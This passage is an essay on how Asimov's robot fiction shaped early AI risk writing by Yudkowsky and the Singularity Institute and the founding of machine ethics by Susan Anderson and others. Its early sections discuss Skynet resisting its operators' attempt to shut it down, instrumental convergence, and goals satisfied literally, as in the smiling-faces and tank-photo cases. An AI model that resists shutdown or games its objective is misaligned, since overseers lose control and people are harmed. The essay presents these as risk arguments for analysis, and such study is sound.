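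Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky complained that storytellers announce what "AIs" will do, such as attack with robot armies or cure cancer. He wanted to know how the outcome depends on what people build. His references include "Runaround" and *The Matrix*, along with Vinge's essay and Good's paper, but his case for Friendly AI does not depend on either story.

Yudkowsky still needed invented cases. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat that happiness as their goal. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent machine might satisfy such a goal by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. He supported this with an anecdote in which the US Army supposedly wanted a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks.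 The researchers had 200 photographs, half of them with tanks. They trained the network on 100 and it sorted the other 100 perfectly, but it later failed the Army's tests. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

The smiling faces example is a story about a wish granted literally, and the tank anecdote may also be fiction. Yudkowsky could find no first-hand report of it and warned readers in a note that it might be apocryphal. He added that failures of this type are a real concern for people who build neural networks, which is enough to support his argument. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular kind of neural network. Whoever was right, Hibbard could dispute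 a specific technical step because Yudkowsky had explained how he thought the failure would happen.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

In a later statement, the Singularity Institute said it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and described robot rebellion as "the stuff of science fiction". It considered indifference a more plausible danger, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

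skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks that people who warn about AI have misjudged the comparison. skluug quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who complained in 2021 about stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity". In 2018, Yudkowsky and the podcast host Sam Harris had likewise dismissed the idea of machines that become malicious for no reason. But the AI in the *Terminator* films, Skynet, doesn't hate anybody. In the first film a character explains that it saw all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to pull the plug, and it fights back.

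This is close to what AI risk writers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to remove whatever might stop it. skluug therefore reduces both the film and the real concern to the same two claims, that people may create AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. In skluug's view, critics have confused Skynet with Agent Smith, who does give a speech about how disgusting people are.

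Yudkowsky had been inconsistent about this in 2001. Early in *Creating Friendly AI* he listed Skynet among the "Evil Hollywood AIs", but in an appendix he took a position consistent with skluug's, writing that the enemy machines in the *Terminator* films lacked the personality to qualify.

skluug accepts some of the objections to the comparison. The time travel is absurd. The war is a fairly even fight, whereas a much more intelligent AI would probably win easily, so the real danger might be "worse than Terminator". And many researchers expect a disaster to develop differently, without one system suddenly becoming dominant. skluug still considers it dishonest to deny a real resemblance because the film sounds silly. It may also backfire, since listeners who hear that the danger is nothing like *The Terminator*, followed by a description of machines wiping out humanity, may wonder what they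 have misunderstood.

The critics are wrong about Skynet's motive, and skluug is right. But the argument in the 2007 essay doesn't depend on Skynet hating anyone. Yudkowsky complained that the films make people think about a war between two sides and forget to ask how the builders' choices affect the outcome. A correct account of the plot doesn't remove that problem. The resemblance also doesn't make the danger more likely, since the screenwriters had no real Skynet to observe. Someone could consistently use *The Terminator* to explain the worry without counting it as a reason to worry. It is harder to say whether audiences would keep the two apart, since the film gives Skynet's motive only a few lines of dialogue and spends most of its length on an armed cyborg.

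### Rejecting the story and keeping its agenda

Yudkowsky wrote that whoever controls the terms of a debate almost controls its outcome. By that standard, fiction had some influence over the Institute, which spent part of its time explaining the errors in other people's stories. It timed the launch of "3 Laws Unsafe" to a film's release. Yudkowsky intended the early sections of *Creating Friendly AI* to clear away the "debris" of badly worded wishes and rebellious machines before he reached what he considered the real problem. Readers who had never seen a robot film would have needed less of this preparation, though Barrett and Keil's experiment suggests they would still have needed some.

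The Three Laws do not seem to have set the Institute's technical agenda. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* deals with questions that the Laws do not raise, such as how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting its own code, or how to stop it from valuing a signal of success more than success itself. The 2011 LessWrong post is indirect evidence for this. Its writer skimmed Yudkowsky's major articles for a rebuttal of rules like Asimov's and found none. Yudkowsky had written one in his glossary ten years earlier, but it should have been hard to miss if the Laws had been guiding his research.

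Other fiction influenced the Institute more positively. It took its name from the singularity that Vinge had described. Yudkowsky recommended novels by Vinge, Pratchett and Greg Egan, and he borrowed a gender-neutral pronoun for AIs, "ve", from one of Egan's books. Grba (2025), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, counts academic studies of existential hazards among the things that speculative thinking about AI contributes to. That would make the Institute's distinction between analysis and storytelling hard to maintain. But it is more useful to ask whether a writer gives reasons that others can check, as Yudkowsky does in much of his work, however speculative its subject.

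Asimov may also have influenced Yudkowsky more subtly, through a shared blind spot. Both concentrated on what to put into the machine's mind. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that this left out politics. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on computers worth billions of dollars, and that the corporations and governments that owned them would choose the AIs' values in pursuit of profit or military and political power. He wanted a public movement to force governments to regulate such AIs. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 against relying on regulation, which he expected to favour unworkable theories, and had put more trust in the researchers on the leading projects.

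Hibbard had identified a real gap, but Asimov probably didn't cause it. Good and Vinge also wrote mainly about what a superhuman machine would do, and programmers naturally look first at the part of the problem they can program. The Institute could easily have had the same priorities without the influence of robot fiction.

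## Susan Anderson's "Bicentennial Man" argument and the founding of machine ethics

Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, rejected Asimov's Laws because they allow people to mistreat robots, whereas Yudkowsky thought the Laws could not control a machine that rewrites its own code. She based her objection on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" and made it in 2005, while she was helping to found machine ethics as an academic field.

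### The 2005 symposium

Anderson's co-founders were Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and their colleague Chris Armen. In 2004 the three presented a paper called "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop in San Jose. The next year they chaired a symposium on the subject, one of a series that AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held each autumn. The Andersons edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006 and a book of essays, *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011).

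In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), an interview with both Andersons, Michael Anderson recalled that when they first had the idea, around 2000, most people thought it belonged to science fiction and would stay there. So they kept to immediate, practical problems, hoping to convince people that the need was real. Robot fiction was partly a nuisance to him because it made a practical subject sound fanciful.

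The contents page for the symposium (AAAI, 2005) lists nineteen papers. Contributors proposed to formalise Kant's ethics, prove by logic that a robot will do only what it is allowed to, train a neural network on moral cases, and collect moral opinions from the web. Only Susan Anderson named Asimov in her title. Most of the titles refer to ethics or computing methods, though a paper can discuss Asimov without naming him in its title. The philosopher Christopher Grau used the 2004 film *I, Robot* to ask whether robots should be utilitarians, who judge an action by its total effect on everyone's welfare.

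### The story as Anderson reads it

Anderson wrote in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* that people who hear what machine ethics is about "often maintain" that Asimov has already supplied an ideal set of rules. Like Emerson a year earlier, she named nobody who thought so. She answered that Asimov's own story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) had rejected the Laws as a basis for machine ethics. She sent the paper to the journal *AI & Society* in September 2005, and the journal published a version with extra notes, Anderson (2007). The publisher counts over a hundred citations of that version.

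In "The Bicentennial Man", an experimental robot called Andrew works as a servant for the Martin family and obeys the Three Laws. He carves a pendant for the youngest daughter, Little Miss, and the family discovers his talent for woodwork. Little Miss helps him win the right to earn money from his work, and then his freedom. A judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to an object with a mind advanced enough to understand and want it.

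Andrew still obeys the Laws, but he starts wearing clothes to look more like people. On his way to the library he meets some bullies, who order him to undress and take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and the First Law stops him from defending himself because he might hurt them. Little Miss's son arrives in time to save him. Andrew later exchanges his metal body for one that looks human, and finally arranges for his brain to fail slowly, as a human brain does. People accept him as a man only after this last change. He dies at the age of two hundred.

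Asimov told Anderson in conversation that he had written the story for a planned volume to mark the bicentennial of the United States. She reads it partly as American history and compares Andrew's struggle with that of African Americans. She also thinks Andrew behaves better than most of the people he meets, because he follows his principles while they give way to irrational fear. From this she concludes that machines could follow ethical principles better than most people do. Computers can apply a rule consistently, but Andrew is good because Asimov wrote him that way, and a machine could apply a bad rule just as consistently.

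Anderson's claim that Asimov rejected the Laws is too strong. Nine years after "The Bicentennial Man", he was still using them in novels and had added the Zeroth Law. The story better supports the narrower claim that imposing the Laws on a robot like Andrew would be unjust.

### An argument in two halves

Anderson argued that the Laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics whether or not the machine has moral standing. A being has moral standing if people must consider it for its own sake when deciding what is right. Her argument has six premises, three for each possibility.

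If the robot has moral standing:

1. Certain characteristics, such as the ability to suffer or to want freedom, give a being moral standing.
2. A robot like Andrew would have most or all of them.
3. The Three Laws would make such a robot a slave, which is wrong.

If it does not:

4. People who mistreat beings that resemble humans become more likely to mistreat humans.
5. Ethical machines will probably resemble humans, at least in the way they function.
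6. The Laws allow people to mistreat robots.

### If the robot has moral standing

Philosophers disagree about the first premise. Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer based moral standing on the ability to suffer, while Kant required self-consciousness. Michael Tooley argued that a being can have a right only if it can want what the right protects. Tibor Machan held that only beings that others can expect to behave morally have rights. Mary Anne Warren listed six characteristics of a person, including emotion. Anderson argued that Andrew meets nearly all of these criteria, so she did not need to choose between them.

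Anderson rejected some of the tests. She thought Machan had confused having rights with having duties, since small children have rights but nobody expects them to respect the rights of others. Grau objected that Kant probably meant more than recognising oneself in a mirror, including the ability to work out the moral law. Anderson replied in the 2007 version that this would also exclude very young children. Her reply counts against anyone who wants a test that all humans pass and no machine could, but it does not show that Andrew would pass Kant's test.

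Anderson based the second premise on what Andrew says and does. He tells his owner that woodwork makes the circuits of his brain "somehow flow more easily", and that this fits the way people use the word "enjoy". He quivers when he realises he cannot protect himself from the bullies. He tells a robot surgeon to operate "upon me", and he tells the judge that he wishes for freedom. Anderson admitted that the evidence for enjoyment and suffering involves "a bit of a stretch".

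Asimov could settle what Andrew feels by writing it down, but an engineer who heard a real robot ask for freedom would have to find out whether it understood the request, and nobody could be sure of the answer. Anderson acknowledged this, writing that a sceptic could always say the robot had simply been programmed to talk that way. Her second premise is therefore safe only as a hypothetical about robots that really are like Andrew. The story works well as a thought experiment about such robots, but it does not help anyone recognise one.

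The third premise depends on Andrew's wish to be free, because obedience deprives him of something he wants. If engineers built a robot that wanted nothing more than to serve, it would be harder to say how the Laws wronged it. Anderson could reply that manufacturing a contented slave is no better than forcing an unwilling one to serve. The philosopher Aaron Sloman has also called the Laws unjust to robots. But the story cannot settle this dispute, because Andrew is an exception even there. His makers turn to more predictable robots after him, and Anderson doubted that anyone would hold those robots morally responsible for what they did.

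### If the robot has none

Anderson drew on Kant's lectures on ethics for the fourth premise. Kant thought that animals have no moral standing and exist only as a means to human ends, but he opposed cruelty to them because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He argued that a master should keep a faithful dog when it is too old to work, since this kindness supports the master's duties to people. Kant called such obligations indirect duties to humanity. Anderson reasoned that Kant would have condemned the bullies for the same reason, along with any laws that left Andrew unprotected from them. In 2007 she added that she did not necessarily agree with Kant about the standing of animals or robots, and was asking only what would follow if they had none.

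Kant's claim is about psychology, so it needs evidence about people. Anderson offered the scene with the bullies as evidence. One of them calls Little Miss's son "pudgy" when he arrives, and Anderson wrote that the mistreatment of Andrew "could (and did)" lead to the mistreatment of human beings. This is fictional evidence in Yudkowsky's sense, since the bully insults the man only because Asimov decided that he should. Even a real incident would prove little, because young men who torment a robot may well have been rude to strangers already.

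The fifth premise limits the argument's reach. Anderson wrote that Kant's reasoning becomes stronger the more a machine resembles a human being, so it must weaken as the resemblance fades. Ordering Weld and Etzioni's softbot to delete itself is unlikely to make anyone cruel. Such a machine has no moral standing and little likeness to us, so neither half of the argument covers it. Anderson expected ethical machines to resemble people because AI researchers try to reproduce intelligent human behaviour. That is plausible for a robot that looks after the elderly, but less so for a program that manages disk space.

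Anderson qualified the sixth premise in a note to the 2007 version. The Laws are commands to robots, so strictly speaking they neither permit nor forbid people to do anything. She thought it natural to read them as permission to mistreat robots if no other moral principles accompany them. People could add such principles, as they do in Asimov's story. After the attack, Little Miss's son campaigns for a law against orders that harm robots and asks whether anyone would treat an animal that way. The legislature passes one, with many qualifications and weak penalties. Anderson left this episode out of her summary, although it anticipates her comparison with animals. It also offers a different remedy, in which Andrew still has to obey the Laws but a human law restrains the people who give him orders.

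Engineers could also make a small change that allows the robot to refuse a stranger's order to destroy itself. Either change would answer much of the second half of Anderson's argument while keeping a ranked set of rules. She showed that the Laws are not enough on their own, but she did not rule out building on them.

### Advice before action

Anderson proposed, for four practical reasons, that researchers begin with a program that advises people and only later build machines that act on ethical principles themselves. An adviser can be limited to a few situations and users. The public would accept it more readily because people would still make the decisions. It can ask its user for facts that a robot would have to discover. When ethicists disagree, it can leave the decision to a person, whereas a robot would have to do nothing or choose arbitrarily.

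Anderson thought a fifth reason was better than any of these. A machine that acts on ethical principles has to know whether its own interests count, so its designers must decide whether it has moral standing, a question that the designers of an adviser can avoid. Andrew's story directly affected her research plan because it was her main example of how hard this question is.

By 2021 she no longer relied on this reason. In the interview she said she didn't think a machine had to determine its own status "in order to decide how it should treat others". She still mentioned that the Laws could encourage people to abuse robots, but her main objection was now to the Laws' fixed ranking. She believed that every duty should sometimes give way to another. Michael Anderson gave the example of a robot's need to maintain itself, which should come first if nothing else is pressing, but not if its user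 would come to serious harm.

The 2005 paper already included this objection, which came from the philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that people have several prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty conflicts with it. A person should keep a promise, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson suggested that a machine could learn such a procedure from cases in which ethicists agree on the answer.

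### One patient, three duties

The Andersons and Armen tried this with MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers about one kind of dilemma. When a competent adult refuses recommended treatment, the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from medical ethics bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each action receives a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

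Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic for a dangerous infection. A relative died soon after taking medicine, and he now believes that any medicine will kill him. One could score the case like this:

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

An irrational fear influenced the patient, so his decision is not fully autonomous, and accepting it scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2.

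MedEthEx learned how to turn these differences into advice by inductive logic programming, a method of finding a general rule that fits a set of examples. It began with the overly broad rule that any action is better than any other, then added conditions until the rule covered every example of a better action and no example of a worse one. Under the team's scoring, the dilemma can take only 18 forms. The team gave the program four of these with the right answers, and the same four with the actions reversed as examples of wrong answers. The rule it found also gave the right answer in the other 14.

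Under this rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. The frightened patient's refusal meets both conditions, so the health worker should try again. If the treatment would do him only a little good, and he would come to no harm without it, she should accept his refusal. The rule therefore treats harming a patient as worse than failing to help him, which agrees with Ross. The team knew of nobody who had stated this rule before.

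Suppose instead the patient refuses the antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief, and fully understands that he may die. Accepting his decision now scores +2 for autonomy, so the difference for autonomy becomes −3. If the health worker just added up the differences, she would still try again, because −3 + 4 + 4 = 5. But MedEthEx recommends accepting the refusal because it is fully autonomous.

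This is surprising because Anderson objected to ranked duties. Within this dilemma, no amount of harm can outweigh a fully autonomous refusal, so respect for such a refusal works much like Asimov's First Law. The difference is where the priority comes from. MedEthEx learned it from ethicists' judgements, and its designers could give it new cases if those judgements changed or if it had to work in another field.

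The 14 correct answers are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the team took the answers from one discussion of similar cases in a book on medical decisions and assumed that other ethicists agreed with those answers. The program also depends on people to supply the facts behind the scores. In the example, the advice changes completely if the health worker decides that the patient's fear has left him fully autonomous. That judgement may be the hardest part of the problem.

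### A robot with a pill to deliver

In their 2010 Scientific American article *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons described what was, to their knowledge, the first robot to rely on an ethical principle to determine its actions. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to remind patients to take their medicine. It could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient, and email an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient refused.

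The doctor first tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine, how much harm the patient could suffer without it, how much benefit he could lose, and how soon each could happen. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm score rises steadily to 2 over eight hours, or 0.25 an hour. If the robot's principle required it to email the doctor once the score reached 1, it would do so after four hours. If missing a vitamin pill could cause a harm of only 0.5, the robot would never email the doctor on those grounds.

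The principle in the article differs from the one MedEthEx learned. It requires the robot to challenge a patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect his welfare. It omits the condition that his decision is not fully autonomous. MedEthEx would leave the religious patient alone, while this robot would report him to his doctor. The Andersons may only have simplified the principle for a magazine. An email to a doctor is also a milder interference than repeated pressure from a health worker, but the missing condition protected a patient's considered choice.

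The Andersons use Asimov as a foil in the article. They quote the Three Laws, mention that others had found inconsistencies in them, and retell the scene with the bullies before introducing their own method. They also imagine a typical day for a more advanced robot called EthEl. When its batteries run low and no resident needs it, its duty to maintain itself takes priority and it goes to recharge. When a distressed resident asks for a nurse, preventing harm comes first. In the actual demonstration, however, Nao could choose among only a few actions, and the Andersons reported no trial comparing its decisions with those of nurses.

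### Other founders

The computer scientist James Gips made much of Anderson's case fourteen years before the symposium, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper he first presented at a workshop in Florida in May 1991. He began by asking how robots that can move about freely ought to behave. He then quoted the Three Laws, dismissed them as "laws for slaves", and did not mention Asimov again outside the reference list. He wanted robots to behave "more like equals, more like ethical people", so he asked what it means for a person to behave ethically.

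In the rest of his paper, Gips surveys ethical theory for programmers. A robot that judges actions by their consequences, for example, could add up wᵢpᵢ for everyone affected, where pᵢ is person i's happiness and wᵢ is how much that person counts. Suppose it can help either its owner, who would gain 3, or two strangers, who would gain 2 each. It should help the strangers if everyone has a weight of 1 (4 to 3), but the owner if the owner's weight is raised to 2 (6 to 4). Gips also discussed Ross's prima facie duties and suggested that an ethical robot might serve best as an adviser. Anderson's paper does not cite him, so she may have combined the same ideas independently.

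Gips used Asimov briefly as a foil. Without Asimov's Laws, his paper would lose its contrast between slaves and equals but keep its opening question and all its theories. He also knew of one working system, which Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford presented at the same workshop. They based it on psychology, although their title, "A Conscience for Pinocchio", comes from a different story about an artificial creature.

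Turing had proposed to test a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner and their colleague Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral test. A judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same kind of situation, and says which acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge does not pick it significantly more often than the person. Allen, Varner and Zinser pointed out that people often behave badly, so a machine could pass and still fall short of what we would want. Neither the test nor this objection depends on Asimov.

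James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, is best known in the field for his 2006 classification of ethical agents. Moor (2007) set it out again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, using "robot ethics" for what most of the other founders called machine ethics. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps its owner be on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards in its design, such as a cash machine's limit on withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can work out what to do from ethical principles, and a full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, as normal adults do.

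Moor gave Asimov's robots as examples of explicit ethical agents. He thought the Laws were inadequate, because a robot under the First Law might leave home to protect strangers or interfere with any plan that involved a risk. But he wrote that the stories "provide a glimpse" of what success would look like. The stories illustrate his classification, but it doesn't depend on them. He supported his main claim, that a machine could make good ethical decisions without being conscious, with the example of an existing machine, the chess computer, which plays well without consciousness.

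Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen gave Asimov more attention in *Moral Machines* (2008). They credited him with foreseeing that robots would need ethical rules, but pointed out that he was writing stories and did not have to build anything. They discussed the Laws as one example of a "top-down" approach, in which designers start with general principles and work out how a machine should apply them. In a "bottom-up" approach, the machine develops its standards through learning or evolution. Wallach and Allen thought designers would probably need both. The Ten Commandments, Kant's ethics and utilitarianism are also examples of the top-down approach, so the distinction does not depend on Asimov.

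### Whether the field needed the stories

These comparisons suggest that machine ethics would have asked most of the same questions without robot fiction. Gips asked how a robot ought to behave before he brought up the Laws. The Andersons took their first dilemma from medical ethics, and engineers were already building systems that remind patients to take their medicine. Anyone who designs such a system has to decide what it should do when a patient refuses. The founders drew their tools mainly from Ross, Kant, Turing and existing AI research.

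The comparison does not cleanly isolate Asimov's influence, though, because all these authors worked when the Laws were already famous. An author who mentions Asimov once, or never, may still have absorbed his picture of a robot with rules in its brain. When the journalist Mitchell Waldrop called for machine ethics in 1987, he invoked the Laws in the same sentence.

The founders' preference for machines that reason from principles may be a trace of that picture. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that everyone at the symposium who discussed how to build an ethical machine had used logic, except one author who used a neural network. The organisers had rejected his paper, though they invited him to present a poster. He wanted them to consider reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. He overlooked the proposal to collect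 moral opinions from the web, but he was right that logic was prominent in the programme.

Anderson's definition of machine ethics excluded work on machines that follow built-in limits but do no ethical reasoning themselves. She classed that work as computer ethics. Asimov's robots are the best-known picture of what she wanted, a machine that does its own ethical reasoning. But philosophers already had a reason to want such a machine, since Kant had distinguished between acting from duty and merely doing what duty requires. Logic was also a standard tool in AI. The stories may have made this goal easier to imagine, but the founders could have arrived at it without them.

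Anderson's question about the robot's own standing is the idea most likely to owe something to fiction. But Gips had already asked in 1991 whether robots count as persons, at the end of a list that included foetuses and whales, and Singer's arguments about animals lead naturally to the same question. Anderson took from "The Bicentennial Man" a connection between this question and the choice of rules, because Andrew's story shows how a rule that protects people can leave a robot defenceless against them. That connection shaped her case against Asimov's Laws much more than it shaped the programs she helped to build. MedEthEx includes duties only to patients, and Michael Anderson explained in 2021 that he and Susan Anderson gave their later robots a duty to maintain themselves so that the robots could go on serving their users.

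## What roboticists said about the Laws

A few roboticists said Asimov's stories had led them into the field, and others were tired of hearing that he had already solved their safety problems. In *The Laws Of Robotics*, an episode of a podcast on human-robot interaction, Bartneck (2021) said that journalists and policymakers often tell researchers this when they bring up machine ethics. Emerson and Anderson had described the same belief without saying who held it. Bartneck's account is first-hand, though it describes people outside the field.

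### Engelberger and Minsky look back

Joseph Engelberger was too old to have read *I, Robot* as a teenager, but some evidence suggests that he knew the stories before Asimov collected them in the book. In a 1982 profile for *The New York Times*, Barnaby Feder wrote that Asimov's robot stories had caught Engelberger's imagination "four decades ago", when he was a physics student at Columbia University. Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* (2016) reprints the opening of the profile. Engelberger turned seventeen in 1942, and magazines had printed five of the nine stories in *I, Robot* before his twentieth birthday in July 1945. Somebody may later have confused these stories with the book.

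Engelberger told Westfair Online at 84 that Asimov had speculated that people could build robots, and that his own response was "Why don't I go ahead and build it?" He said he had read everything Asimov wrote and that it "had an impact on what I was doing".

This leaves out the inventor George Devol, who designed the basic technology. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Devol and Engelberger met at a party in 1956, where Engelberger said that Devol's programmable arm sounded like a robot to him. In Electronic Design's *Joseph Engelberger* (2008), Engelberger recalled that Devol had "just gotten" a patent for it, but Devol had only applied for one by then and did not receive it until 1961. Engelberger therefore recognised Devol's invention from his reading, rather than setting out to build what Asimov had imagined.

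That recognition may still have mattered. Devol had tried to interest established companies, including IBM, and he told Feder that Engelberger "was the one that listened". Someone who loved robot stories was perhaps readier to listen than most businessmen. But Engelberger said that Devol had scared businessmen off by "spilling the whole dream out", and that he himself had kept quiet about some of it. He evidently did not expect fiction to persuade his customers, even if it had helped to persuade him.

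By 1982 Engelberger's company had a prototype called Isaac, after Asimov, which was supposed to serve coffee to the directors, heat snacks in a microwave oven and wash the dishes. The company did not plan to sell it, but Engelberger saw it as the forerunner of household robots. A robot that helps around the house is much closer to Asimov's Robbie, a nursemaid, than a factory arm that unloads hot metal is. In his eighties Engelberger still wanted a robot that could find its way around his home and talk with him.

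People often quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that after "Runaround" appeared he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. The dates fit, since he was born on 9 August 1927, according to Academy of Achievement's *Marvin Minsky, Ph.D*, and was fourteen when the story came out in March 1942. But he credited the story with raising a general question about minds, not with giving him any of the Laws. His early work included neural networks, which contain no ranked list of rules like the Laws.

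Both men were describing their youth decades later, when they were already famous. Their statements are good evidence that they read and enjoyed Asimov, but weaker evidence that he changed what they did. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 science students in the 1940s read Asimov, and that 1% of the readers and 1% of the others went into robotics. Six of the ten future roboticists could truthfully say that they grew up on Asimov, even though reading him made no difference to how many students entered the field. To find an effect, one would also have to ask students who chose other fields, such as chemistry. Engelberger may still be right about himself, since he at least named a decision that he connected with the stories.

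### McCauley writes to his colleagues

Lee McCauley, a robotics researcher at the University of Memphis, wanted to know whether others in his field had ever considered implementing the Laws. McCauley, who had read Asimov since high school, learned from Asimov's essays that the writer fully expected future robots to follow the Laws, because he saw them as describing the safety measures in any tool. Around 2006, McCauley sent "a handful of e-mails" to researchers he had met or whose papers he knew, and he posted his question and five of the replies on a University of Memphis page, *The 3 Laws of Robotics*.

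His message began with the public's fear of intelligent robots, which he blamed on the media and Hollywood. He then listed the Laws, explained that Asimov imagined them built so deeply into a robot's brain that it could not break them, and asked how "implementable" they might be in future. He did not ask whether the Laws had influenced anyone's work, so the replies can't show whether Clarke was right that the Laws affect roboticists "if only subconsciously".

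None of the five thought that engineers could simply install the Laws. Even a random sample of five would be too small to establish a consensus. If 45% of all researchers disagreed with them, five chosen at random would still all be sceptics about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). McCauley chose his five from people he knew or had read, and he called the responses unscientific, so they are useful mainly for the reasons they give.

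James Kuffner of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that computers deal only with logical or numerical problems, and asked how he was supposed to encode "come to harm". Weld and Etzioni had avoided this difficulty by leaving users to list what they wanted to protect.

Doug Blank, a computer scientist at Bryn Mawr College, thought that even the concept of "human" was too hard, because most robots could not recognise a person. A robot would also need to understand harm, intention and self, and to work out in advance whether an action would break a rule. Machines have since become far better at recognising people, but better vision does not remove Blank's other objection. He expected the behaviour of a robot with all these abilities to emerge from many lower-level systems, none of them written in terms that people could read, so nobody would know where to put the Laws. He compared the task to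 brain surgery that makes people obey the law, and asked how many millions of neurons the surgeon would have to adjust. The robot could follow spoken rules, but only about as well as people do.

David Bourne, also of Carnegie Mellon, noted that a robot can look for people in the way before it swings an arm. But it may fail to see someone, and looking is itself an action that may have consequences, so the robot could go on checking forever. Bourne concluded that nobody can know for certain whether an instruction will hurt someone, but that the robot should look anyway.

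Bourne also disliked ranking the Third Law last. People make many mistakes when they program robots, so a robot should question an order that would damage it, just as a computer asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. Most robots already refused to exceed the speed or force they were designed for. Bourne compared Asimov's ranking to a chain of command in which a private goes to his death on an officer's order. This makes sense if the officer knows more, but armies make exceptions for commanders in the field who know more than headquarters. On Mercury, the robot Speedy likewise knew more than Donovan, who was unaware of the gas near the selenium pool.

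### Safety without the Laws

Maja Matarić of the University of Southern California wrote that all roboticists know the Laws but nobody takes them seriously enough to put them in a robotics textbook. In her experience, the software that keeps a robot safe is complex and spread throughout the system, and does not break down into a hierarchy of rules. She added that the goals behind the Laws are a priority for any robot that works with people, so "the spirit is very much alive and well".

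If Matarić was right about the textbooks, that is evidence against engineers having learned their methods from Asimov, because students learn methods from textbooks. It is weaker evidence about engineers' motives, which textbooks leave out. Engineers also hardly needed Asimov for the "spirit" she mentioned.

The design researcher Donald Norman was more generous. In *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?* (2001), the notes for a conference talk, he wrote that the Laws were premature but had "much to recommend them". He found rough versions of all three in existing machines. Lift doors stop when their sensors detect a person, robots follow commands, and many robots have sensors that keep them from falling down stairs. Sony's robot dog, Aibo, returned to its charger when its power ran low even if its owner wanted to play, which puts the Third Law above the Second.

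The comparison helped Norman find questions that designers had left open, such as whether an order to move forward should override a sensor that detects a person in the robot's path. He also thought two assumptions in the Laws would not hold for real robots. Asimov's robots carry out commands alone, but Norman expected people and robots to work in teams, which need rules about keeping each other informed. Asimov also assumed that one central controller applies the rules in order. Norman expected many local controllers that influence one another, which would turn the rules into weights. "Runaround" had already treated the Second and Third Laws as weights, which is why Speedy circles.

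Norman used the Laws as a checklist, and a checklist can be useful whether or not its author knew any engineering. The makers of a lift door wanted it not to crush people. The First Law describes part of what they wanted, but the door does not follow the Law in any meaningful sense.

### Sloman's objection and McCauley's oath

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, told McCauley that he had always found the Laws "pretty silly", because they express "a form of racialism or speciesism". He wrote that people should ask whether engineers ought to build the Laws into robots before asking whether they could. He imagined a robot as intelligent as a person, which had been around as long and had as many friends and dependents, and saw no reason why it should live under different ethical laws from ours. The Second Law would oblige it to abandon those dependents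 if any passer-by told it to.

Sloman's objection is close to Anderson's argument about Andrew, but he stated the conditions directly instead of relying on the story, so readers don't have to decide what Andrew really feels. He had also ended a 1978 book with an epilogue on cruelty to robots. Like hers, his objection applies only to robots that are like people in the ways that matter.

Sloman thought designers of other robots had the same responsibilities as designers of nuclear power stations, chemical plants or dams. He considered most threats from robots in the foreseeable future tiny by comparison, partly because progress in AI was so hard. He was confident that more intelligent machines would be less likely to share our greed, nationalism and religious intolerance, because they would have "far better goals to pursue". He didn't explain why their goals would be better. Yudkowsky's traffic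 controller has none of those vices, but it runs people over because its goal doesn't include them.

McCauley used the replies in his 2007 paper, "AI Armageddon and the Three Laws of Robotics". He expected public fear to be the biggest obstacle to intelligent robots, and he argued against the idea that robots would rebel. He concluded that the Laws were impractical but that the ethical issues behind them were at the front of researchers' minds. His evidence for the second claim is thin, because he had just asked the researchers about these issues. He therefore wanted roboticists to hold themselves to something like the Hippocratic Oath, which would preserve the spirit of the Laws. He also cited three essays from the "3 Laws Unsafe" website, so the Singularity Institute's campaign had reached at least one working researcher.

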